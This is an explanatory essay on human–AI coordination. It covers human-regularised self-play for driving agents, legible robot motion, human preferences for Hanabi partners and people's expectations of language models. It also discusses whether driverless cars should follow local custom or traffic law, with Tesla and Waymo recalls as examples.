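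An agent that started self-play from a clone of human play, but without the penalty for departing from it, drifted away from human play as training went on. When planning, Bakhtin and colleagues' agents also allowed for other players who stay close to human habits, but gave those habits very little weight in choosing their own moves.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the method to driving. Their agents practised in 200 recorded scenes, earning one point for reaching the destination and no other reward, with a regularisation weight of 0.06. In new scenes with replayed human traffic, agents trained by plain self-play collided in 27% of cases and human-regularised agents in 15%. The clone collided about as often as the human-regularised agents but reached its destination in 44% of cases, compared with their 76%.

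The human-regularised agents picked up some of the clone's errors. They left the road in 9% of cases, half the clone's rate but above the 7% for plain self-play, and the rate rose as Cornelisse and Vinitsky increased the regularisation weight.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Those agents had practised for 140 million steps over five days. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator to run 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics card. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and λ was 0.075. For the human reference, the researchers cloned the expert drivers who drove Waymo's recording cars, using between 10 minutes and 30 hours of their driving.

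They compared the results with plain self-play and with SMART, an imitation model. The best version of SMART had learned from the whole Waymo dataset, which amounts to 52 days of driving. Each policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes of replayed traffic:

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived with no collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
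| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Human-regularised | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Human-regularised | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Human-regularised | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Human-regularised | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. This rule excludes collisions in which a replayed vehicle drives into the car from behind.

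Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought little further improvement. The human reference helped even though the 30-minute clone completed only 37% of the scenes cleanly on its own. But as in the 2024 study, cars with a human reference left the road more often than cars without one, so the share of clean arrivals was almost the same with 30 minutes of data as with none. Fewer collisions are probably worth the extra road departures, since the collisions also became milder. The worst impact changed the car's speed by 7.4 metres per second, compared with 14.8 under plain self-play.

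The largest change was in pace. Cars trained by plain self-play rushed to their destinations in about 3.8 seconds on average, while the human-regularised cars took 6.4. Human data also reduced the cars' average distance from the position of the human driver they replaced, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres ahead or behind and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres to one side. Videos of the runs show the human-regularised cars keeping more distance, cutting in less and giving way at junctions. A reward for arriving does not cover these behaviours, so the cars must have learned them from the human reference.

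The 30-minute figure counts only the driving that the clone imitated. The maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and these mattered a great deal. With only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was about 14%, with or without human driving data. Each destination is also somewhere a person actually drove, so it probably reveals something about which lane to be in.

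The advantage over imitation also shrank where coordination was hardest. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the car with 30 minutes of data had an at-fault rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.7% for the best SMART model and 4.9% for plain self-play. It still cleanly completed more than twice as many of these scenes as SMART did.

All these figures come from recorded traffic that does not react, so they leave out the influence on human drivers that Sadigh describes. A replayed driver never brakes for a car that pulls out, so a pushy car collides where a real driver might have let it in. A replayed driver also never waves the car through, loses patience behind it or learns to take advantage of it. The test measures whether a car can fit in around what people did on one occasion, when a human was driving in its place.

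Cars can also do well on this test for the wrong reason. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly against replayed traffic, their at-fault rate in that traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than any figure in the table. But the same cars did worse than self-play cars when they drove among copies of themselves, which react to other cars as replayed traffic does not. When the researchers filled the 200 hard scenes with simple rule-based cars that brake to keep a safe gap, 30 minutes of human data lowered the at-fault rate only from 3.8% to 2.8%, a smaller gain than with replayed traffic. The rule-based cars are not people either, but the comparison suggests that replay may overstate the benefit of human data.

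### Stating the principles instead

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did test their agents with live human partners, though in a much simpler setting. Two players at screens controlled a pedestrian and a car on straight paths that crossed, and could only speed up or slow down. Each began with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50. If they collided, both lost all their points, and the car lost a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150. The highest possible combined score was 150, which required one player to cross first without either changing speed. An encounter lasted about six seconds.

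The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 participants, sorted them by the two players' combined score, and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They identified three principles, each with its own measure.

**Outcome predictability.** A small neural network estimated, moment by moment, the probabilities that the pedestrian would go first, that the car would, or that they would collide. The uncertainty at each moment is the entropy

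h = − Σ p × log₂ p

over the three outcomes. It is 1.58 when all three are equally likely and about 0.5 when their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. In good encounters it fell quickly, because one player soon made it plain who would go first. Added up over the whole encounter, a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best encounters from the rest.

**Complementary priorities.** Yang and colleagues call complementary priorities "value alignment", a phrase that usually means something else in AI research. They used the players' speeds to calculate an angle for each, ranging from 0° for someone who pushes ahead regardless to 90° for someone who gives way entirely. The two angles added up to about 90° in good encounters, less when both pushed ahead and more when both hung back. The sum is a rough measure, since it is also 90° when two players hesitate equally at 45° each.

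**Awareness of who has the advantage.** In successful encounters, a player who started closer to the crossing or moving faster tended to go first. The car went first more often than the pedestrian when they started equal, presumably because the pedestrian had more to lose.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions of language models, together with running values of the entropy and the angles. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small, fast network to reproduce the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They did the same for three other sets of instructions: one that plainly described the game, one that told the model to predict the other player's next move first, and one that told it to fear collisions more than losing. Then 24 new participants played 72 encounters each against the four networks, without knowing that all their partners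 were machines.

With the three principles, the agent and its partner together scored 43% more than human pairs had in the earlier experiment, and nearly four times as much as with the plain description. Most of the gain over human pairs went to the human partners. Calculated from the reported percentages, the agent's score was about 52 points per encounter and its partner's was about 68, compared with about 42 for each player in a human pair.

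It is less clear how much of this is due to the principles. The total with them was only 12% higher than with the agent told to fear collisions, so simple caution had already brought the total to about 28% above the human pairs. Two players who collide lose 250 points between them, and much of the advantage over people may come from avoiding this. The 12% difference between the two agents is the better estimate of what the principles add.

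They did seem to affect more than caution when an agent met a copy of itself. Agents without the principle about advantage scored worse in these encounters, because two identical agents tend to act the same way when they need to act differently. A difference in starting position lets them settle who goes first.

### Why the best examples made worse drivers

Yang and colleagues also trained four agents by behavioural cloning, on progressively narrower selections of the human encounters. One learned from all of them, including collisions, and another only from those in the best third of the score range. The clones played against one another and against the four networks from the language model, with 1,000 games for each pairing and role. None of the clones matched the agent with the three principles, and the one trained only on the best encounters did worse than the other three.

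Good examples did not keep the mistakes out because, according to Yang and colleagues, this agent never saw a failing encounter being rescued. In the best encounters, one player gives way early and the other goes through, so the data contain no moment when both have sped up and one has to brake hard. As soon as a partner behaves differently, the agent faces a situation missing from its training. This is covariate shift again, made worse by selecting only the best encounters.

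A second reason is probably that the outcome of an encounter depends on both players. Someone who accelerates towards the crossing appears among the best encounters if the other player gave way, and among the collisions otherwise. An agent trained only on the successes will learn that accelerating is safe. Selecting by result therefore does not select the players who made good decisions. The same would apply to training a driverless car on journeys that ended without an accident.

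The clones played only against other programs, so nobody knows how well they would have played with people. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating trajectories cannot recover the logic of human coordination, but their experiment is too narrow to show this. They tested small networks with nothing to correct their errors, and did not try human-regularised training, in which a clone too weak to drive by itself still supplied useful habits.

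### Following conventions without copying behaviour

The imitation model SMART is the clearest evidence that resembling human drivers and driving well among them are different targets. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, the version trained on the whole dataset scored 0.755, the human-regularised cars 0.725 and plain self-play 0.680. Yet in replayed human traffic, SMART had more than twice the at-fault collisions of the human-regularised car with 30 minutes of data, and completed far fewer scenes. The gap between the self-play and human-regularised cars shows that some resemblance helped, but SMART's closer resemblance did not make up for its weaker driving.

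Both studies had to add something to the human data to distinguish good conduct from bad. Cornelisse and colleagues added a reward, which needs a simulator and a clear idea of what counts as failure. Yang and colleagues added principles that people can read and argue about. But the team had to extract them by hand from a game with two players and one crossing, so a threshold of 5.27 means nothing at a roundabout. Their agents also adopted whatever norm the players followed. Late in an encounter, the instructions were for the car to be assertive and the pedestrian to give way because the pedestrian had more to lose, which is nearly the reverse of the British rule H2.

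Human-regularised training has its own weakness in social dilemmas. Suppose that 90% of drivers hold back when the road beyond a junction is full, and that entering gains a car 1 point. With a weight of 0.1, the formula that almost eliminated late braking makes the machine enter 99.96% of the time, because it treats a norm that disadvantages the follower exactly as it treats a mistake. At a weight of 10, the machine would enter only 11% of the time, close to the human rate, but it would also brake late 9% of the time. No single weight keeps the norm and removes the lapse. The reward would have to include the harm to the drivers who are blocked. Yang and colleagues did something similar in a further experiment, where they used reinforcement learning to train agents with a reward that included the other player's expected score. Those agents had the highest combined scores of all the programs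 tested, although the researchers had also changed several other parts of the reward.

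## Do people predict a machine better when it behaves as a person would?

A machine that behaves like a person may not be easier to predict. Engineers who design machines this way often hope that it will also have this benefit, because everyone has a lifetime of practice at anticipating other people. Their reasoning depends on three doubtful assumptions: that people predict one another well, that they expect the same things from a machine as from a person, and that a machine that has acted like a person so far will keep doing so in new situations.

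### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility, which roboticists had tended to treat as the same thing. A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement.

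Their formulas for the two assume that the observer expects efficient movement. Write C[ξ] for the cost of a path ξ, which could simply be its length. Then

predictability(ξ) = exp( −C[ξ] )

so the cheapest path is the most predictable. Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, averaged over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

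The weight f(t) shrinks as time passes, so early clarity counts for more. The probability itself comes from Bayes' rule, as Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain. In simplified form,

P(G | path so far) is proportional to P(G) × exp( −detour for G )

where P(G) is how likely she thought goal G beforehand. The detour is the cost so far, plus the cheapest way of getting from here to G, minus the cheapest way of getting to G from the start.

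Suppose two bottles stand 60 cm ahead of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot has to pick up the right-hand one. It can reach straight for it, a path of 60.8 cm, or swing out 20 cm to the right of centre and come back in, a path of 67.7 cm. If predictability falls exponentially with path length, by a factor of e for every 5 cm, the swing is only about a quarter as predictable as the straight reach.

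Halfway through the straight reach, the hand has hardly given anything away. If it were going to the left-hand bottle, it would have made a detour of just 3 cm, so the odds on the right-hand bottle are e^(3.1/5), or about 1.9 to 1. Halfway through the swing, the hand has made a detour of 7 cm if it is going to the right and 18 cm if it is going to the left. The movement is odd either way, but much odder for the left-hand bottle, and the odds are 8.7 to 1. An observer who starts with no opinion would give the right-hand bottle these probabilities:

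| Share of the way forward | Straight reach | Swing to the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 55% | 70% |
| Half | 65% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 83% | 94% |
| All | 98% | 98% |

With a weight that falls steadily to zero at the end of the motion, legibility is 0.61 for the straight reach and 0.74 for the swing. The goal is unclear for most of the straight reach, which is the path everyone would expect, and clearer from the swing, which hardly anyone would choose.

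Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human actor took a direct or exaggerated path towards one of two neighbouring objects. Some drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Viewers rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to their expectations on a 7-point scale. They guessed the goal correctly sooner with the exaggerated path, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 on a measure where random answers would average 2.5. Both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

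The results were clearest for the dot, out of the three figures. For the human actor, the published p-value for the difference in expectations is 0.28, which would normally count as no difference. Dragan and Srinivasa list it as support, though, so the value may be a misprint. Exaggeration also helped less when a human did it, perhaps because viewers lose confidence as soon as a person moves a little strangely.

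In a second experiment with the dot, more exaggerated swings made the goal clearer up to a point and then stopped helping. When another 90 people saw only the first half of the movement, those shown the most extreme path were less sure of the goal than those shown a moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

### Showing which way to pass

Later experiments have found larger effects where the direct path is very ambiguous. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a dot towards one of two objects that lay in almost the same direction, while a program inferred which one they wanted and helped them steer. The screen froze when the dot was halfway there, and participants said which object the program had picked. They were right in 54% of trials when the program helped along the shortest path, barely better than chance,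 and in 96–99% when it chose movements that distinguished between the two objects.

In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible help reduced the effort people put into steering by 27%, but each reach took 12% longer. In the first experiment, the most legible of the three settings was the clearest, but people rated it no better to collaborate with than the moderate one, and some found it too assertive.

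In these tasks, people need to know the machine's goal. Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor, however, can already see that it is going to the other end, and wants to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared several ways for a robot to move in this situation. Forty-five people walked up and down a corridor while a robot came the other way. In one condition the robot only avoided collisions. In another it picked a side at random and moved over early. In two others it also moved over early, but chose the side based on what the pedestrian was doing.

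This experiment comes close to testing convention against legibility, because people in the corridor had a customary side. The robot that gave no signal passed on that side in 76% of encounters, mostly because the pedestrian chose it. The robot that picked a side at random and signalled it early did so in 51%. Yet with the random robot, robot and pedestrian were on course to pass at a comfortable distance 1.22 seconds before they met, compared with 0.28 seconds for the robot that gave no signal. People also walked more smoothly beside the random robot, so they benefited more from an early signal than from settling late on the customary side.

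Goyal and colleagues chose the timing measure after seeing the data, and people's own reports of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ between conditions. People rated the random robot no more competent than the silent one. They gave their highest ratings to the two robots that signalled early and adapted to the pedestrian. Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it. The robots that signalled and adapted still settled the encounter about a second or more earlier than the silent one.

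### What people expect of a robot

The robot HERB was the exception in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment. Its exaggerated reach matched viewers' expectations at least as well as its direct one. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people which path they expected HERB to take, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was too big to pass the other object safely, and another thought it would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, a fourth to grasp the bottle from above, and a fifth to push against the other object for support.

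So people had differing ideas about what robots are like, and did not simply expect the robot to reach as they would. Researchers in automated planning call a plan explicable if it fits the observer's model of the agent, meaning what she believes about its abilities, its aims and its situation. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which developed the idea, distinguishes this model from the one the robot actually plans with. If a robot's wrist cannot turn, its best path may be a roundabout one that looks senseless to an observer who assumes a human wrist. The robot can then choose a worse plan that looks reasonable, or explain the difference so that the observer corrects her model.

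Explicability is broader than legibility, because an observer may know what the robot is trying to do and still be baffled by how it does it. Human-like behaviour is explicable if the observer thinks of the agent as a person, or as something that works like one, but may not be otherwise. For example, some viewers would have been surprised if HERB, which has large hands, had reached quickly past another bottle as a person would.

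Drivers who don't know they are dealing with a machine presumably expect it to behave like a person. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) put 20 drivers in pairs in a motorway-merging simulator and told them they would meet only each other. In half of the trials, the other car was actually automated, with a controller that plans around how a human driver is likely to respond. The drivers looked at this car for longer than at one driven by a person. Afterwards, some described the automated cars as unpredictable, hesitant or reckless.

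This is evidence for making machines behave as people would, since unfamiliar driving took up attention that drivers need for other things. But Scarì and colleagues tested only one controller, and the comments mention abrupt changes of speed. A car that drove smoothly but followed an unusual rule for merging might not have had the same effect.

### Hanabi partners that people can follow

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared two machine partners in the card game Hanabi. One was an Other-Play agent, which learned the game by training with shuffled colours, and the other was SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. People played with both without being told which was which, then rated them. The game scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred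 SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every question, including how well they understood it and how much they trusted it.

Tests among programs would not have predicted this. In a later study, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured how well a range of agents played with copies of themselves and with unrelated programs:

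| Partner | With its own copy | With unrelated programs |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (rules) | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 23.9 | 16.4 |

The learned agent was the more adaptable of the two by a wide margin, and people still liked it less.

The result may be due to SmartBot's use of common human conventions, to its fixed rules, which a person can work out after seeing them applied a few times, or to both. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Testing a partner that follows simple rules unfamiliar to human players would help separate them, as would testing one that imitates people, including their inconsistencies.

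The 2025 study had 241 people play with eight agents, ranging from a program that made random moves to several off-belief agents, which interpret hints mostly by their literal content. Siu and colleagues left out agents trained to imitate people because nobody had released any, so this study does not settle the question either. It confirms that a team's final score is a poor predictor of how much people like their partner. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were and how often it made plainly good moves, such as playing a card already known to be playable, or plainly bad ones, such as discarding such a card. Siu and colleagues conclude that designers should train agents to avoid moves that look irrational to a human partner, even if they do no harm. This is again a recommendation to make agents explicable, which doesn't require them to play as a person would in other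 respects.

### Expectations of language models

People who deal with a language model cannot watch it move, so they have to predict its behaviour from its words, what they have heard about such systems, and their experience of people who write like that.

One way to measure what people expect other players to do is a beauty contest, a game in which each player picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best answer about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best answer is about 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0, the only equilibrium. But picking 0 is a mistake against ordinary players. If nine others choose 20, the average is 18 and the target 12, so 20 is closer than 0. A player's choice therefore shows how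 far she expects the others to reason.

*Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which the same people played for money against humans and against language models. They chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them picked 0. Most of the difference came from the participants who were best at strategic reasoning. Those who picked 0 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

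These players expected the models to play differently from people, and they changed their own play before the models had done anything. Whether this helped them depends on what the models chose. A model that played as people usually do would have surprised them by choosing a higher number than they expected.

People also form expectations during use, when they see a model succeed at one thing and conclude that it can do another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, in which someone saw whether a question had been answered correctly and then judged whether the answerer would get a different question right. People's judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict, but they were a poor guide to how the models performed. Where mistakes had serious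 consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers had led people to trust them on too many other questions.

This inference is sensible when applied to people. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn fractions first. A model may not have acquired its abilities in that order. The more its answers resemble those of a knowledgeable person, the more readily people make the same inference about it, so the answers they have seen can make them worse at predicting the next one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones get far more questions right, but that alone would not make their mistakes occur where people expect them.

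The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in a 2025 essay that the mismatch between human and machine mistakes is itself dangerous. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what people know or when they are tired, and people often show that they are unsure. Society has built its safeguards around these patterns. Schneier and Sanders argued that language models make mistakes scattered across subjects, with no loss of confidence, so a model may handle a hard problem and then assert something obviously false.

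An assistant is easier to supervise when its mistakes are concentrated in one topic than when the same number are scattered. Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions, ten on each of 20 topics, and gets ten wrong. A supervisor checks one answer from every topic. If all ten mistakes are in the one topic the assistant doesn't understand, she is certain to find one, and she then knows where the other nine are. If they are scattered at random, there is about a 34% chance that she finds none, and finding one doesn't help her locate the rest.

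Schneier and Sanders discuss two remedies. One is to make models err more as people do. The other is to build checks that suit machines, such as asking the same question many times in different words, which would exasperate a human expert. The argument is strongest where mistakes are scattered across many kinds of task. If a model reliably fails at one kind, people can learn not to give it that task, however strange the failure looks.

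### Habit, custom and the first encounter

People are only partly predictable, and a machine that copies the full range of their behaviour is no more predictable than they are. If 90% of drivers give way at a certain junction, an observer who expects every car to give way will be right nine times out of ten, with human drivers or with a machine that copies them. If the machine always gives way, she will be right every time, including the first. Where people are evenly divided, she can only guess what a machine that copies them will do, but she could learn any fixed rule it followed instead.

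*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 50 drivers in a simulator dealt with three kinds of automated car at a junction. One kind never yielded, one always yielded before going on, and one decided with the help of a network trained on encounters between human drivers. Based on the trial counts, the car that never yielded went first in 95% of encounters. The human went first in 76% of encounters with the car that always yielded, and in 58% of those with the car that used the network. Even when the human had right of way, they went first in only 69% of encounters with the car that used the network.

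The counts record who went first but not whether the drivers predicted it, so they measure something closer to Yang and colleagues' outcome predictability than to Dragan's predictability. They also give a reason not to value regularity for its own sake, because the most regular of the three cars never yielded, even when it was the other driver's turn.

People learn some machine habits more easily than others. In a study by Carroll and colleagues, human cooks learned to keep out of the way of a partner that always took the same route. The motion of a robot arm is harder to learn. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary results in which practice helped people predict an arm that moved fairly naturally, but had severe limits when the arm moved less naturally. A person can remember and apply a rule such as "it always gives way", but the rule behind the motion of an arm with many joints may be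 impossible to pick up by watching, even if it is perfectly consistent.

People who have learned a machine's habits may still respond to it in different ways. The automated cars in the merging simulator had their own colours, and 13 of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Five of them said they had begun to take the initiative, for instance by overtaking early, while seven had become more cautious. People may therefore behave in more varied ways around a machine they have learned to recognise than around one they take for an ordinary driver.

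This learning takes repeated encounters, and many people will meet a given kind of machine for the first time at a crossing or a junction. They lack the prior knowledge that enters the legibility formula through P(G), which was 50% for each bottle in the example. If an observer has learned that this robot takes the right-hand bottle nine times out of ten, she can be 92% sure of its goal a quarter of the way through a plain straight reach. Knowing the robot's habits helps her more than the exaggerated swing did. But if custom has taught her to expect the left-hand bottle nine times out of ten and the robot is reaching for the right-hand one, she gives the right-hand bottle only a 49% chance halfway through even the exaggerated swing.

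A machine that departs from a strong custom therefore needs a clearer signal, or more time, to make itself understood by a stranger. The corridor robot could afford to choose its side at random because the custom there was fairly weak and the robot moved at about a third of walking pace. A car usually has neither advantage. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a test for driverless vehicles that takes the time into account:

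time at which the intention becomes clear ≤ time at which the other person must commit herself − time she needs to respond

If a pedestrian has to decide within two seconds whether to step out, and needs one second to respond, the car has one second to make its intention clear. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for a maker of driverless trucks, require the developer to explain any departure from expected motion. They do not ask the car to imitate an average driver, since recordings of human driving may contain unsafe habits. A car that follows a familiar custom can more easily make its intention clear in time, because the pedestrian already half expects what it will do. A car that follows its own rule can still do so by slowing down earlier, which gives the pedestrian longer to work out what it is doing.

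## Should a driverless car follow local custom or the letter of the law?

Local drivers can more easily anticipate a car that drives as they do, but some of what they do is illegal. On an American freeway with a limit of 65 miles per hour, most traffic may be doing 75. At a stop sign on a quiet street, many drivers slow to walking pace and roll through. A driverless car that obeys the law in these places may surprise the driver behind it. If a maker programs its fleet to follow custom instead, the cars will break the law many times a day.

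### Four customs

Speeding with the flow of traffic comes closest to being a convention. Drivers benefit from matching one another's speed because differences make them brake, bunch up and overtake. A shared speed of 65 miles per hour would prevent this just as well as 75. But unlike the choice between driving on the left and the right, the choice of speed is not arbitrary, because a faster car needs more distance to stop. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one at 65 and the other at 75, the faster car is still travelling at 37 miles per hour where the slower one stops.

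Rolling through a stop sign does little for anyone except the driver and perhaps an impatient one behind. It can also make coordination harder, because at an American all-way stop whoever stops first goes first, and a full stop shows the others a driver's place in the queue.

Edging forward to claim a turn is different, because the law barely covers it. In 2009 one of Google's test cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. A car that stops, waits its turn and then creeps out breaks no rule, and it shows other drivers that it is about to go.

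The law also allows a driver with priority to give it up, and in slow traffic many people expect her to let someone in now and then. A driverless car that never did so would annoy people, even though it was acting legally. But if it gave way every time, it would hold up everyone behind it and might encourage a driver to pull out in front of a vehicle in the next lane.

So only the first two customs conflict with the law. The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton have argued that a driverless car should sometimes follow custom even when that means breaking the law. They say human drivers do not treat traffic rules as absolute, so a car that does will not fit in among them or win their acceptance.

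In other cases, strict obedience seems to serve nobody. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 18 specialists in automated driving watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to, but the car could not legally cross the solid double yellow lines to overtake. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rules. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car may depart from a rule, within limits, when strict compliance would undermine more important values and the car can justify the departure.

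That is roughly what a sensible person does, but a person decides case by case, while a manufacturer has to decide for every car at once. Suppose one in ten thousand of these overtakes is a bad misjudgement. Most human drivers would go years without making one, but a fleet that overtook ten thousand cyclists a day would make about one a day.

### Rule-breaking as a product feature

In 2020 Tesla began giving some customers driver-assistance software, which a human has to supervise, that was programmed to break a rule by rolling through stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report, the car did this only at all-way stops, at no more than 5.6 miles per hour, when every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 or less, visibility was good, and the software had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In January 2022, after meetings with the federal road-safety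 regulator, Tesla recalled the 53,822 cars that had the software and removed the function by a remote update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

The recall had a safety rationale, though it can look pedantic because human drivers who roll through stop signs are rarely as careful as Tesla's conditions required. Those conditions depended on what the software had detected, and a full stop is most useful when a driver has missed something. It gives the driver another second to look and a child at the kerb another second to be seen. Tesla's function also applied to tens of thousands of cars, whereas a driver who rolls through relies on her own eyes and takes the risk in only one.

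Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, made its cars follow local custom more closely in 2025. The cars had been so cautious that they held up traffic, and a company manager told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had to drive more assertively for Waymo to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. People there noticed the cars changing lanes more readily and pulling away sooner.

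In September 2025, after this change of style, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. In December the company recalled the software of about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal throughout the United States. It isn't clear that the change caused either problem. A car can pass a school bus because it is programmed to drive too assertively or because its software has misread the scene, and these faults need different remedies.

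The state has since closed the gap that the San Bruno officers encountered. Officers can now cite a driverless car for a traffic violation, as the title of California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* indicates. This makes it riskier for a manufacturer to let its cars follow customs that break the law. A human driver who speeds with the rest of the traffic relies on the police not stopping everyone, but a company that programs its cars to speed leaves a record of every offence.

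### The patrol cars on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break to clear debris from Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow traffic and keep it behind them until the road is clear. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless Waymo came up to the line of waiting cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo then stayed in line.

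Custom and law both required the car to wait here. The difficulty was reading an informal signal. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wonders whether the car recognises police only when their lights are flashing. The human drivers could also see that a whole row of people had stopped and left a usable gap empty. Even someone who had never seen a traffic break could work out from this that the gap was not for her. A car that treats the vehicles around it merely as obstacles will detect only free space in the gap.

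The day before, three Waymos had driven into an active closure on Route 101, south of the city. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists 13 earlier entries into closed freeway work zones. After those, Waymo suspended freeway service in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It resumed freeway service in the summer with new software.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).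 Waymo said an incident on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries.

One remedy is to teach cars to understand a weaving patrol car. Another is to give officials a separate way to signal to machines, which California's new rules partly do. Emergency officials may send a company an electronic request for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This works better for a building fire than for a traffic break, where an officer has to stop the nearest cars in seconds. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* notes that Waymo had also agreed procedures for freeway driving with the highway patrol before it launched the service. On the day, however, officers had to improvise with their own cars.

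### Which human is the model?

People who want a car to drive like a human seldom say which human driver it should imitate. Three answers are in use, and they come from quite different sources.

Researchers calculate the average driver's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in an area by the number of miles people drove there. That average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and teenagers showing off. It is a fair measure of the driving that a driverless car replaces, but a low standard for how well the car could drive.

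British law sets a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts already judge human drivers by nearly the same phrase. Driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below this and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. The standard has no numerical threshold. Magistrates and juries apply it case by case, using their own sense of how decent drivers behave, so it can take in custom as well as the written rules.

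United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping include a model of a human driver that engineers can run on a computer. The model allows the driver 0.4 seconds to judge that a car cutting in is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the driver travels 19 metres in that time. The automated car has to avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided.

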